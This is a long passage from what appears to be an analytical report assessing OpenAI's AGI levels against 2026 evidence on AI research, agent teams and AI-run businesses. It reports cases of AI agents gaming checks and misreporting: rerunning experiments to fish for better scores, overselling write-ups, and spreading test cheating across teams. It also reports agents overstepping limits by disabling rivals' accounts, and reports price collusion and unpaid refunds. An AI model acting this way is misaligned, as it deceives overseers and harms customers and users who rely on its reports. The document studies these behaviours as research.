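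Two other facts affect how much to trust it. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was close to METR's. In a document published in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic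 had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement between the estimates is reassuring about the arithmetic, but they all rely on Anthropic's data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

A doubling in the models' rate of progress would mean a much more than twofold speed-up for the people building them. Cotra (2026) calculated the size of that speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

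AI progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. Suppose compute contributes *c* to the growth rate and algorithms contribute *s*, for a total of *c* + *s*. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the total requires algorithms to contribute *c* + 2*s*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times as much as before. That is three times as much if the two contributions were originally equal, or 2.5 times if algorithms originally contributed twice as much as compute.

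Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its old path, labor has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Cotra used a factor of two to three for algorithmic progress, so labor would have to speed up by a factor of four to nine. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 was a factor of ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

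A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with people still setting all the priorities and judging all the results. If AI can't speed up a share *f* of researchers' work, their work as a whole can't go more than 1/*f* times as fast, even if the rest takes no time. If setting priorities and judging results used to take a fifth of researchers' time, for example, the limit would be fivefold. So either AI was already speeding up some of those decisions at Anthropic, or they took less than a tenth of researchers' time, or the tenfold figure is too high. The last seems quite likely if Anthropic's agents need help as often as OpenAI's do.

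### Google DeepMind's October report

Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of this kind in its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

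On November 29, The News International reported on an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, in an article titled *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements can both be true. AI could be doing a great deal of useful work while progress stays on its old trend, if progress would otherwise have slowed because improvements are getting harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of work more recent than the October data. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, so the October report is the better guide to Google DeepMind's rate of progress. The contrast with Anthropic is also smaller than "no significant speed-up" and "twice as fast" suggest, since METR's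 estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included and to 1.1 under one alternative analysis.

### METR's judgment tasks

Company data on how researchers and models divide the work can't show whether models could choose research questions, because researchers may keep those decisions for themselves. They may enjoy making them, or their employer may want people in charge. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested this ability more directly, using tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research.

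In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers, who do this work themselves, scored the designs. A good evaluation measures something worth knowing and isn't easy to score well on without the ability being tested. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, emphasized that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This is consistent with METR's ratings if a design can reach METR's bar without being good enough for METR to use. The ratings are more informative about the order in which capabilities arrive, because they show that AI judgment of this kind improved within a year. They don't show how fast it is improving, because a doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal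 grades. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI researchers also have to weigh arguments when they choose between untested ideas. Developers can't easily train this skill with verifiable rewards, because no program can compute whether a philosophical argument is good.

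Neither task tests every part of choosing what to research. A model could be poor at designing evaluations and still have good ideas about how to train a network. But the models had every opportunity to do the work themselves in both tasks, and they still showed the weakness that OpenAI's usage figures suggest.

### Carrying out a whole project

Choosing the topic is not the only part of AI research that models cannot yet fully do. Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents a topic and asks them to do the rest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a better way to train a language model further after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips and no internet access. The trial compared their work with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent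 human paper that neither model had seen.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for training time, the figure was 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, then oversold the results in their write-ups. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

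Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, but they still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 could not match the result even when given the paper. These agents therefore had trouble executing a good idea as well as finding one. The trial covered one method and a small number of runs, and even newer models have since come out, but it is the most direct test so far of a complete AI research project.

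The models' habit of rerunning experiments may also help explain why mathematics went better. A useless training method will eventually look good by chance if a model tests it enough times, but Lean will reject a false proof however many times a model submits it.

### One rung or two

In AI research, AI became useful for carrying out projects before it became good at choosing them. OpenAI assumes the same order in its two goals, which place an intern that works on well-defined tasks 18 months before a researcher that sets its own questions.

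One response is to split level 4 in two. The lower half would be solving new problems that a person has set, and the upper half would be deciding which problems are worth working on. This split works well for mathematics. The models that solved open problems in 2026 clearly belong in the lower half, and none is yet known for posing a question that mathematicians then took up.

It works less well for AI research. The research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, is very close to what OpenAI's spokesperson called an agent (level 3) in 2024. It is better described as level 3 applied to a laboratory than as half of level 4. The InnovationEval agents were given their problem, as the lower half of level 4 allows, and still found nothing new that helped much.

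AI research reached level 4 some time ago by the loosest definition, "AI that can aid in invention", since METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration. If the AI itself must come up with the innovation, the public evidence suggests that AI research had not reached level 4 by December 2026. On that stricter definition, AI research is one of the better cases for OpenAI's order, because agents do a large share of the work and innovators have yet to arrive. But the same generation of models was already producing new mathematics, so the order may not hold in other fields.

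## Teams of agents and AI-run businesses

The top level of OpenAI's ladder is AI that can do the work of an organization. That could mean many agents dividing one large technical job, as an engineering department does, or a system running a business with customers, suppliers and changing conditions. By late 2026, agents had done the first kind of work on a very large scale, but AI-run businesses had a much weaker record.

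### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, including all the steps a human reader would skip. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a project to do this in 2024, and it was expected to take years. Dozens of Claude agents formalized the proof between August 7 and 17, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many as there are in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

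The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. Prove2Me is the platform that solved this problem. It stores a project as a graph in which each theorem is linked to the smaller theorems it depends on, and the work went roughly like this:

1. An agent split a theorem that was too hard to prove at once into smaller statements and added them to the graph.
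2. Other agents usually checked that a new statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it.
3. Agents looked up which statements were ready and proved them in parallel. Each statement and each proof had its own file, so agents rarely got in one another's way.
4. Lean accepted or rejected each proof. At the end, a separate program confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's.

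The agents also corrected one another's plans. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an agent that expected one lemma to take a few days. Another agent noticed that the lemma depended on a theorem expected to take months. The agents were worse at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish an important part of the proof, and they finished it that evening.

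The only mathematics or Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally set a priority, such as asking for a particular theorem soon. But Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had also designed Prove2Me, the platform that did much of a project manager's work.

Anthropic later reran the project without the platform or the researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the rerun, in which one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. The agents shared their progress through an ordinary database and merged their files with Git, a standard tool for combining programmers' work. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the first team. The comparison isn't a fair measure of how much the agents had improved, because Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements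 to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The first team had to work out most of that plan itself.

### The classification of finite simple groups

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the AI company Axiom Math, reports that dozens of agents formalized an even larger proof in 24 days. The theorem is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

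| | Fermat, August | Fermat, rerun | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Initial plan | Agents, following a published proof | 60 statements from Anthropic | 108 milestones from Axiom |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities | None | Axiom's engineers and mathematicians |

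People did more here than in either Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, and Axiom's staff gave the agents a blueprint before the work started. An article on the Chinese site Huxiu says the milestones were broken down further into about 380 smaller tasks.

The agents couldn't simply translate the published proof, because parts of it were wrong. Most of the errors were minor, but 34 needed real attention. The most serious was in a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Repairing it required a new result in group theory, which Huxiu says the system proved in collaboration with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. So even checking known mathematics can require some invention, though very little compared with the whole project.

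### Teamwork without a proof checker

Mathematics suits teams of agents unusually well. Agents can rely on a theorem exactly as stated without trusting the agent that proved it, because the proof checker Lean rejects any proof that doesn't establish the statement. In ordinary software, by contrast, two changes can each work alone and still break the program together.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that reached the common version fell steeply as the group grew. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked in the same files and still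 merged their changes. All the games were bad, and making one agent the chief executive changed little.

Another experiment tested whether groups of agents could combine what their members knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent showed which was right. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always correct. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

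Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. This tendency makes it less useful to have agents check one another. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, 0.1% of errors get past all three when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they all miss the same errors.

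Conflicting instructions caused worse trouble. Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program into three different languages, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed they were being sabotaged and retaliated, for example by disabling one another's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce, but most conflicts between older models ended by force or never ended. Companies often have departments with incompatible goals, so an AI organization would need to handle such conflicts routinely.

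### How cheating spreads

A group can also pick up bad behavior that its members rarely show alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming exercises that included a defective automated test. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the agents were instructed not to get around the test and could report it instead.

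In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record before. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

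Testing agents individually could easily miss this risk. If each agent in a team of 20 has a 4% chance of cheating on its own, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. If the others see that cheat accepted, most of the team may follow, even though each agent would have looked fairly honest when tested alone.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how cheating spreads better than how often it starts. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case at Google DeepMind where cheating started without being planted. While 100 Gemini agents were working on 71 mathematical conjectures, one found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated, but roughly a quarter reported it. Even in mathematics, then, a team's reliability is limited by that of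 the program that decides what counts as success.

The effect also depends on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the defective test in all 84 of Vaid's trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a codebase and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No agent copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that the danger comes from the rules for accepting work, not from the code agents read. Claude's resistance in Vaid's trials suggests that the choice of model may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

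### Project Vend

Running a business requires much less technical skill than formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, but no tool catches bad business decisions the way Lean catches errors in a proof. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people at Andon Labs did the physical work.

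When Claude ran a shop, it was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but bad at making money. It sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told some of them to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also didn't take a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 took over, with better tools for tracking stock and costs. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic also added an agent as chief executive, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment, such as refunds, about eight times as often as it refused them. Simple procedures, such as making Claude check prices and delivery times before promising anything,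 helped more. People introduced these procedures after noticing what was going wrong.

The improved shop was still easy to exploit. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the AI running a version of the shop in their newsroom to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The reporters were trying to cause trouble, but this is still a serious weakness because a shop can't choose its customers.

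### Vending-Bench and paid work

Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation that can be used to compare models. An agent starts with $500 and has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee for its vending machine. In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But Claude's worst run ended with less money than it started with, and in another run the model treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to contact the FBI.

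Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with about $5,478, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,018 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Some of Claude's profit came from promising refunds and not paying them. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, competing agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A rising balance can therefore come from conduct that would get a real company into legal trouble.

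The Remote Labor Index tests paid work more directly. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 completed freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%, or nine projects.

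The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Judging by its METR time horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 would complete about a third of software tasks of that length, if its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does. The gap between that and its 3.75% success rate on these projects roughly measures how much harder it is to satisfy a client than to pass a test. However, many of the projects also involve images, sound or 3D models, which METR's tasks do not.

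All of these business and freelance results come from models much older than the best ones of December 2026. They therefore show that this part of level 5 is arriving late, but not how far away it still is. The newer evidence is indirect. For example, the latest models fail to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees.

*When a town of AI agents cannot coordinate* (Neely, 2026) summarizes an experiment with 100 agents in a simulated town. When the number of tourists rose sharply, business revenue went up, but very few restaurants changed their menu prices and wages barely moved. The agents could carry out transactions but mostly failed to notice that conditions called for different ones. The experiment comes from a single preprint and the economy was simulated, so it is weak evidence about real companies.

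### Does an organization need innovators?

OpenAI's ladder puts organizations above innovators, but many human organizations invent nothing, as Manheim pointed out in 2024. The best AI example is the Fermat project, in which agents did an enormous amount of organized work to confirm something mathematicians already believed. Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

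The project shows that the job required little innovation, but not that a team of models incapable of innovation would have succeeded. The models it used might have been capable of innovation, since Claude had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture a few weeks earlier.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents whose combined abilities are general even though no member's are. For example, four agents could together write a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One would search for news, another would extract figures from company filings, a third would analyze the figures with code, and a coordinator would assign the work and write the summary. On this view, a group could reach level 5 before any single agent reached level 4.

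The logic is sound, but current evidence supports only part of it. Tomašev and colleagues would consider a group of agents a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved problems, across a wide range of subjects, that none of its members could solve. A single agent probably could not have finished formalizations this large in a reasonable time. But the Fermat agents all ran on the same model, so using more of them mainly added speed and memory, not complementary skills.

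Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities comes closer to a real division of labor. A group of 45 agents built its own tools, and its members specialized in different kinds of flaw. The group found 266 vulnerabilities, and a set of independent agents had found only 12 of them. However, about half of the 266 were in code the independent agents had not been told to search, and the two methods were about equally efficient in the code both had covered. In the experiment with hidden facts, by contrast, most groups did far worse than one well-informed member would have done.

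### The parts of level 5 that came early

Teams of agents could divide up large technical jobs early on. A team of Claude agents had written a C compiler by spring 2026, before the large mathematical discoveries began in May. According to Anthropic, the agents divided that work in a very simple way. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, so that the others would choose something else. By August, teams could complete projects that people had expected to take years. In each case, the goal was fixed and a program could check the pieces.

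AI agents still lack most of the abilities needed to run a business. By early 2026 they could manage a modest version, ordering stock, answering customers and making a profit in a simulation. They have not shown that they can resist manipulation, respond to changes in demand or keep a group honest when its checks are imperfect. Those weaknesses have more to do with dependability than with invention, so unfinished work on level 3, rather than the absence of level 4, seems to be holding back the rest of level 5.

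## The observed order against the ladder and expert predictions

Level 5 of OpenAI's ladder contains one ability that arrived early and another that is still mostly missing. Levels 3 and 4 are similarly mixed, so a fair comparison needs more than one row per level. The table dates seven capabilities, starting at level 2. A dash means that no public evidence showed the capability by December 2026.

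| Capability (level) | First demonstration | Reliable performance | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (2) | September 2024, o1-preview | Late 2024, when o1 beat experts with doctorates | 2025, inside products such as deep research |
| Coding agents (3) | Spring 2024, SWE-agent | Late 2024, over half of SWE-bench Verified | 2026, at least at AI companies |
| Computer-use agents (3) | Spring 2024, early agents on OSWorld | Second half of 2025, over half of OSWorld | – |
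| Evaluator-driven discovery (4) | December 2023, FunSearch | May 2025, AlphaEvolve | Limited: Google from 2025, cloud customers from July 2026 |
| Discovery by general models (4) | Early 2026, minor Erdős problems | August to October 2026, OpenAI's two releases | – |
| Agent teams (5) | By spring 2026, a C compiler | August to October 2026, formal proofs only | – |
| Running a business (5) | By December 2025, Project Vend's second phase | – | – |

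The standard for "reliable" varies by row. An agent counts as reliable if it completes at least half of a set of short tasks. No system solves half of the open problems people give it, so the discovery rows use the date when a method produced new results across a large set of problems. This lower standard makes discovery look early. The last column has the weakest evidence, because companies publish few figures on how much customers depend on a product.

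### Which pairs follow the ladder

Seven capabilities make 21 pairs. Three pairs, such as coding and computer use, share a level, so the ladder predicts an order for the other 18.

| Date used | In the ladder's order | Reversed | Too close or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Reliable performance | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable performance, with several days of work required of agents | 10 | 4 | 4 |
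| Wide use | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Coding agents and computer-use agents were first demonstrated before reasoning models, and FunSearch came before all three. In the sixth reversal, Claude was running a shop without regular losses before general models solved their first open problems.

A random order would agree with the ladder on about half of the pairs, so agreement on 11 out of 17 is unimpressive. The pairs that agree also depend on the capabilities that arrived last. Reasoning, coding agents, computer-use agents and evaluator-driven discovery had all appeared by the end of 2024. The ladder predicts an order for five of the pairs among these four, and all five arrived in the opposite order.

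Three of those five reversals depend on treating o1-preview as the start of reasoning. If prompted chains of thought count as reasoning, it goes back to at least 2021 and comes first, but OpenAI placed chatbots that reasoned this way on level 1.

The ladder does very well when judged by reliable performance. The only reversal is that AlphaEvolve set mathematical records before computer-use agents could complete half of a set of two-minute tasks. But reasoning arrived only a few weeks before coding agents, in fall 2024, and the ladder's score falls sharply under the OpenAI spokesperson's definition of agents, which requires them to do several days of work. Under that definition, coding agents arrived between spring and fall 2026, and computer-use agents have not arrived. AlphaEvolve then comes before both kinds of agent, and agent teams and discovery by general models also come before computer-use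 agents.

The wide-use row has no reversals, mainly because half of its pairs can't be judged. Only reasoning and coding agents have clearly reached wide use.

### Is the ladder cumulative?

Arrival dates are good evidence about whether the ladder describes the usual order. The ladder is also a cumulative scale if each system that passes a rung also passes all the lower ones, which has to be checked using individual systems' results.

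Social scientists call a cumulative scale a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, who developed it in the 1940s. In arithmetic, for example, if every pupil who can do long division can also multiply, and every pupil who can multiply can also add, then a pupil who scores two out of three can add and multiply but not do long division. With five rungs there are 32 possible combinations of passes and failures, and a Guttman scale allows only six.

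Real data rarely fit perfectly, so Guttman measured the fit with the coefficient of reproducibility:

*CR* = 1 − errors / entries

An entry is one system's result on one rung. The number of errors is the smallest number of entries that would have to change to make every system's results fit the scale. Researchers conventionally accept a scale if the coefficient is at least 0.90.

The next table applies this to six systems, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Level 2 requires matching experts with doctorates on hard questions, level 3 requires completing half of a set of short tasks, and level 4 requires finding something new.

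| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

AlphaEvolve passes level 1 only because the Gemini models inside it can hold a conversation. Giving it a pass on level 2 as well would not change its number of errors.

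With two errors in 30 entries, the coefficient is 0.93, so the ladder passes. But the six systems don't differ from one another on level 1 or level 5, so those levels raise the coefficient without testing the order. Without them there are 18 entries, and the coefficient drops to 0.89, just below the threshold.

A second measure, the coefficient of scalability, corrects for this by comparing the number of errors with the number expected from guessing the more common result on each rung. Those guesses would be wrong three times on level 2, three times on level 3 and twice on level 4, eight in total. The coefficient is therefore 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, above the usual minimum of 0.60. It is the same with or without the two uninformative rungs.

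Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes level 3 because it scored 53% on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands scaffold. In Anthropic's own scaffold it scored 49.0%, five issues short of half of the 500. If that score is used instead, the model fails level 3 and is no longer an exception. The reproducibility of the three informative rungs then rises from 0.89 to 0.94, which changes the ladder's result from a fail to a pass.

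A stricter definition of level 3 changes which models are exceptions but doesn't reduce the number of errors. If an agent has to complete several days of work with 80% reliability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra all fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet now fits the scale, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't, because it has made discoveries without being a dependable agent. There are still two errors, and the coefficient is again 0.89.

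The choice of systems affects the coefficient just as much. Adding two more ordinary chatbots would raise it to 0.92, and companies have released dozens of models that would fit the scale. The six systems were picked because they were interesting, so the coefficient they give can't be representative.

The 0.90 convention also suits questionnaires better than it suits the order of AI capabilities. Researchers tolerate some inconsistent answers as noise because a person may have misread a question. AlphaEvolve's discoveries are not noise, so they count against a strict prerequisite whatever the coefficient is.

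A high coefficient also wouldn't prove that lower rungs are prerequisites. Household appliances can form an approximate Guttman scale because people tend to buy them in a similar order, even though a dishwasher works without a refrigerator. AI models differ mostly in general capability, so stronger ones would tend to pass more rungs even if no rung depended on another.

### A hierarchy built from failures

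*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, from January 2026, bases its order on the mistakes agents made. Researchers at the data company Surge AI gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online store for computer parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61%. The table shows one failure from each of the hierarchy's five levels.

| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Amazon's Nova 1 Pro looked for customers in the "gold" loyalty tier by entering "gold" as a customer ID |
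| 2. Planning | Nova 1 Pro searched for orders using a product's name in place of its ID, without looking up the ID first |
| 3. Adaptability | Three models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled it "VortexLabs", and reported that the store didn't carry those graphics cards |
| 4. Groundedness | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from 2024 when the task was about 2025 |
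| 5. Common sense | A customer wrote that the name on the account "should be set to Sarah Kim", and GPT-5 tried to rename the account instead of using the name to find it |

Weaker models failed mostly on the first two levels, and the strongest ones mostly on the last two. People would expect nearly the opposite from a human employee, who would understand Sarah Kim's message on the first day but might need a week to learn the software.

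The order is less certain than the five levels suggest. A model that can't search the database never gets far enough to misread a customer's message, so weak models had few chances to show a lack of common sense. Their failures show which mistake came first in a task, but not which ability they lacked most. Surge AI left counting the failures at each level to future work, so nobody can yet calculate a coefficient of reproducibility for this hierarchy. The company also built the test environment, and all the tasks came from one kind of job.

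Even so, the hierarchy describes the later cases better than a single level for agents. Agents learned to use tools and persist at tasks before they could handle unclear instructions or run a shop without giving products away. However, all five of the hierarchy's levels fall within OpenAI's level 3, so it provides no evidence on whether agents come before innovators.

### What AI researchers expected

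Predictions that experts made in advance are a useful comparison for the ladder. In October 2023, nine months before OpenAI presented its levels, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

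Each respondent considered four tasks, so every task received about 250 estimates. For each task, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The predicted date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which is not quite the same as the median respondent's answer.

The journal version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in 2025, lists all 39 tasks in order of predicted date. The outcome is now fairly clear for nine of the ten tasks below, and partly clear for proving publishable theorems. Many of the actual dates are upper limits, meaning AI may have been able to do the task earlier. For example, an agent that can recreate a 16,000-line program could also build a payment website, even if nobody has formally tested this.

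| Task | Predicted place among the 39 | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 1 | 2028 or earlier | Done by 2023 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2 | 2028 or earlier | Done by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 5 | 2028 or earlier | Done in 2019 |
| Build a website that handles payments | 14 | 2028 | Feasible by spring 2026 |
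| Download and fine-tune a language model | 18 | 2028 | Feasible by summer 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 30 | 2033 or earlier | Feasible by August 2026 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in popular software | 33 | 2033 or earlier | Feasible by late 2026 |
| Install the wiring in a new home | 36 | 2040 | Not yet |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, including choosing them | 38 | 2045 | Proofs since 2026, but not the choice of theorems |
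| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 39 | 2050 | Done by October 2026 |

The first three dates look odd because the survey kept tasks from earlier rounds even if AI could already do them. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checked predictions from 2016, dates the poker achievement to 2019.

The largest error is in the last row. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems that the task gives as examples, but the task also requires the AI to work "without more input from humans", and Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the proof. OpenAI's August and October results are better evidence, because the task allows other long-standing problems too and almost all of the October results came from a single prompt. Either way, the prediction was about 24 years too late.

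The prediction about proving publishable theorems is harder to score because the full task includes coming up with the theorems, and people posed the problems that models solved in 2026. The predicted date was 19 years too late if proving theorems is enough, but it may still turn out to be right if the AI must also come up with them.

The respondents were much closer on practical software work, where their predictions were off by at least two years. They expected more than two decades to pass between an AI that could build a payment website and one that could solve a famous open problem. The actual gap was probably a year or two. They got the order of those two tasks right, but anyone who planned around the predicted dates would have been badly misled.

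The respondents also got some of the order wrong. They expected a robot to wire a house ten years before an AI solved a long-standing mathematical problem. They expected AI to replicate a published study by 2035 and to carry out and write up a good machine learning study by 2042, both before it proved publishable theorems. In 2026, models were solving hundreds of open mathematical problems, while agents in Epoch AI's trial struggled to reproduce one training method, let alone improve on it. That trial is too small to show that replication is still infeasible, but machine learning researchers seem to have underestimated how hard their own field is relative to mathematics.

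The respondents did not think mathematics would be easy to automate. Grace and colleagues also asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was "computer and mathematical" work, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and health care with 56. This may be because the respondents knew the difficulties of their own work best.

### The experts' order and OpenAI's

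Many of the survey's tasks fit OpenAI's levels, although the survey doesn't use those levels. Essays belong roughly to level 1, the Putnam contest to level 2, payment websites and fine-tuning to level 3, and open mathematical problems to level 4.

On this reading, the experts agreed with OpenAI that innovation would come last. They disagreed about the middle of the ladder, because they expected two agent tasks to come before the Putnam contest, the hardest test of pure reasoning, and a third, patching a security flaw, to come slightly after it. The respondents therefore did not treat expert reasoning as a requirement for agency, and the early agents of 2022 to 2024 support that view.

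OpenAI's ladder and the expert survey both put mathematical discovery too far from agency. The ladder gives no dates, so this error is easier to see in the survey, where experts expected a delay of 22 years between the two.

### How the wording changed the answers

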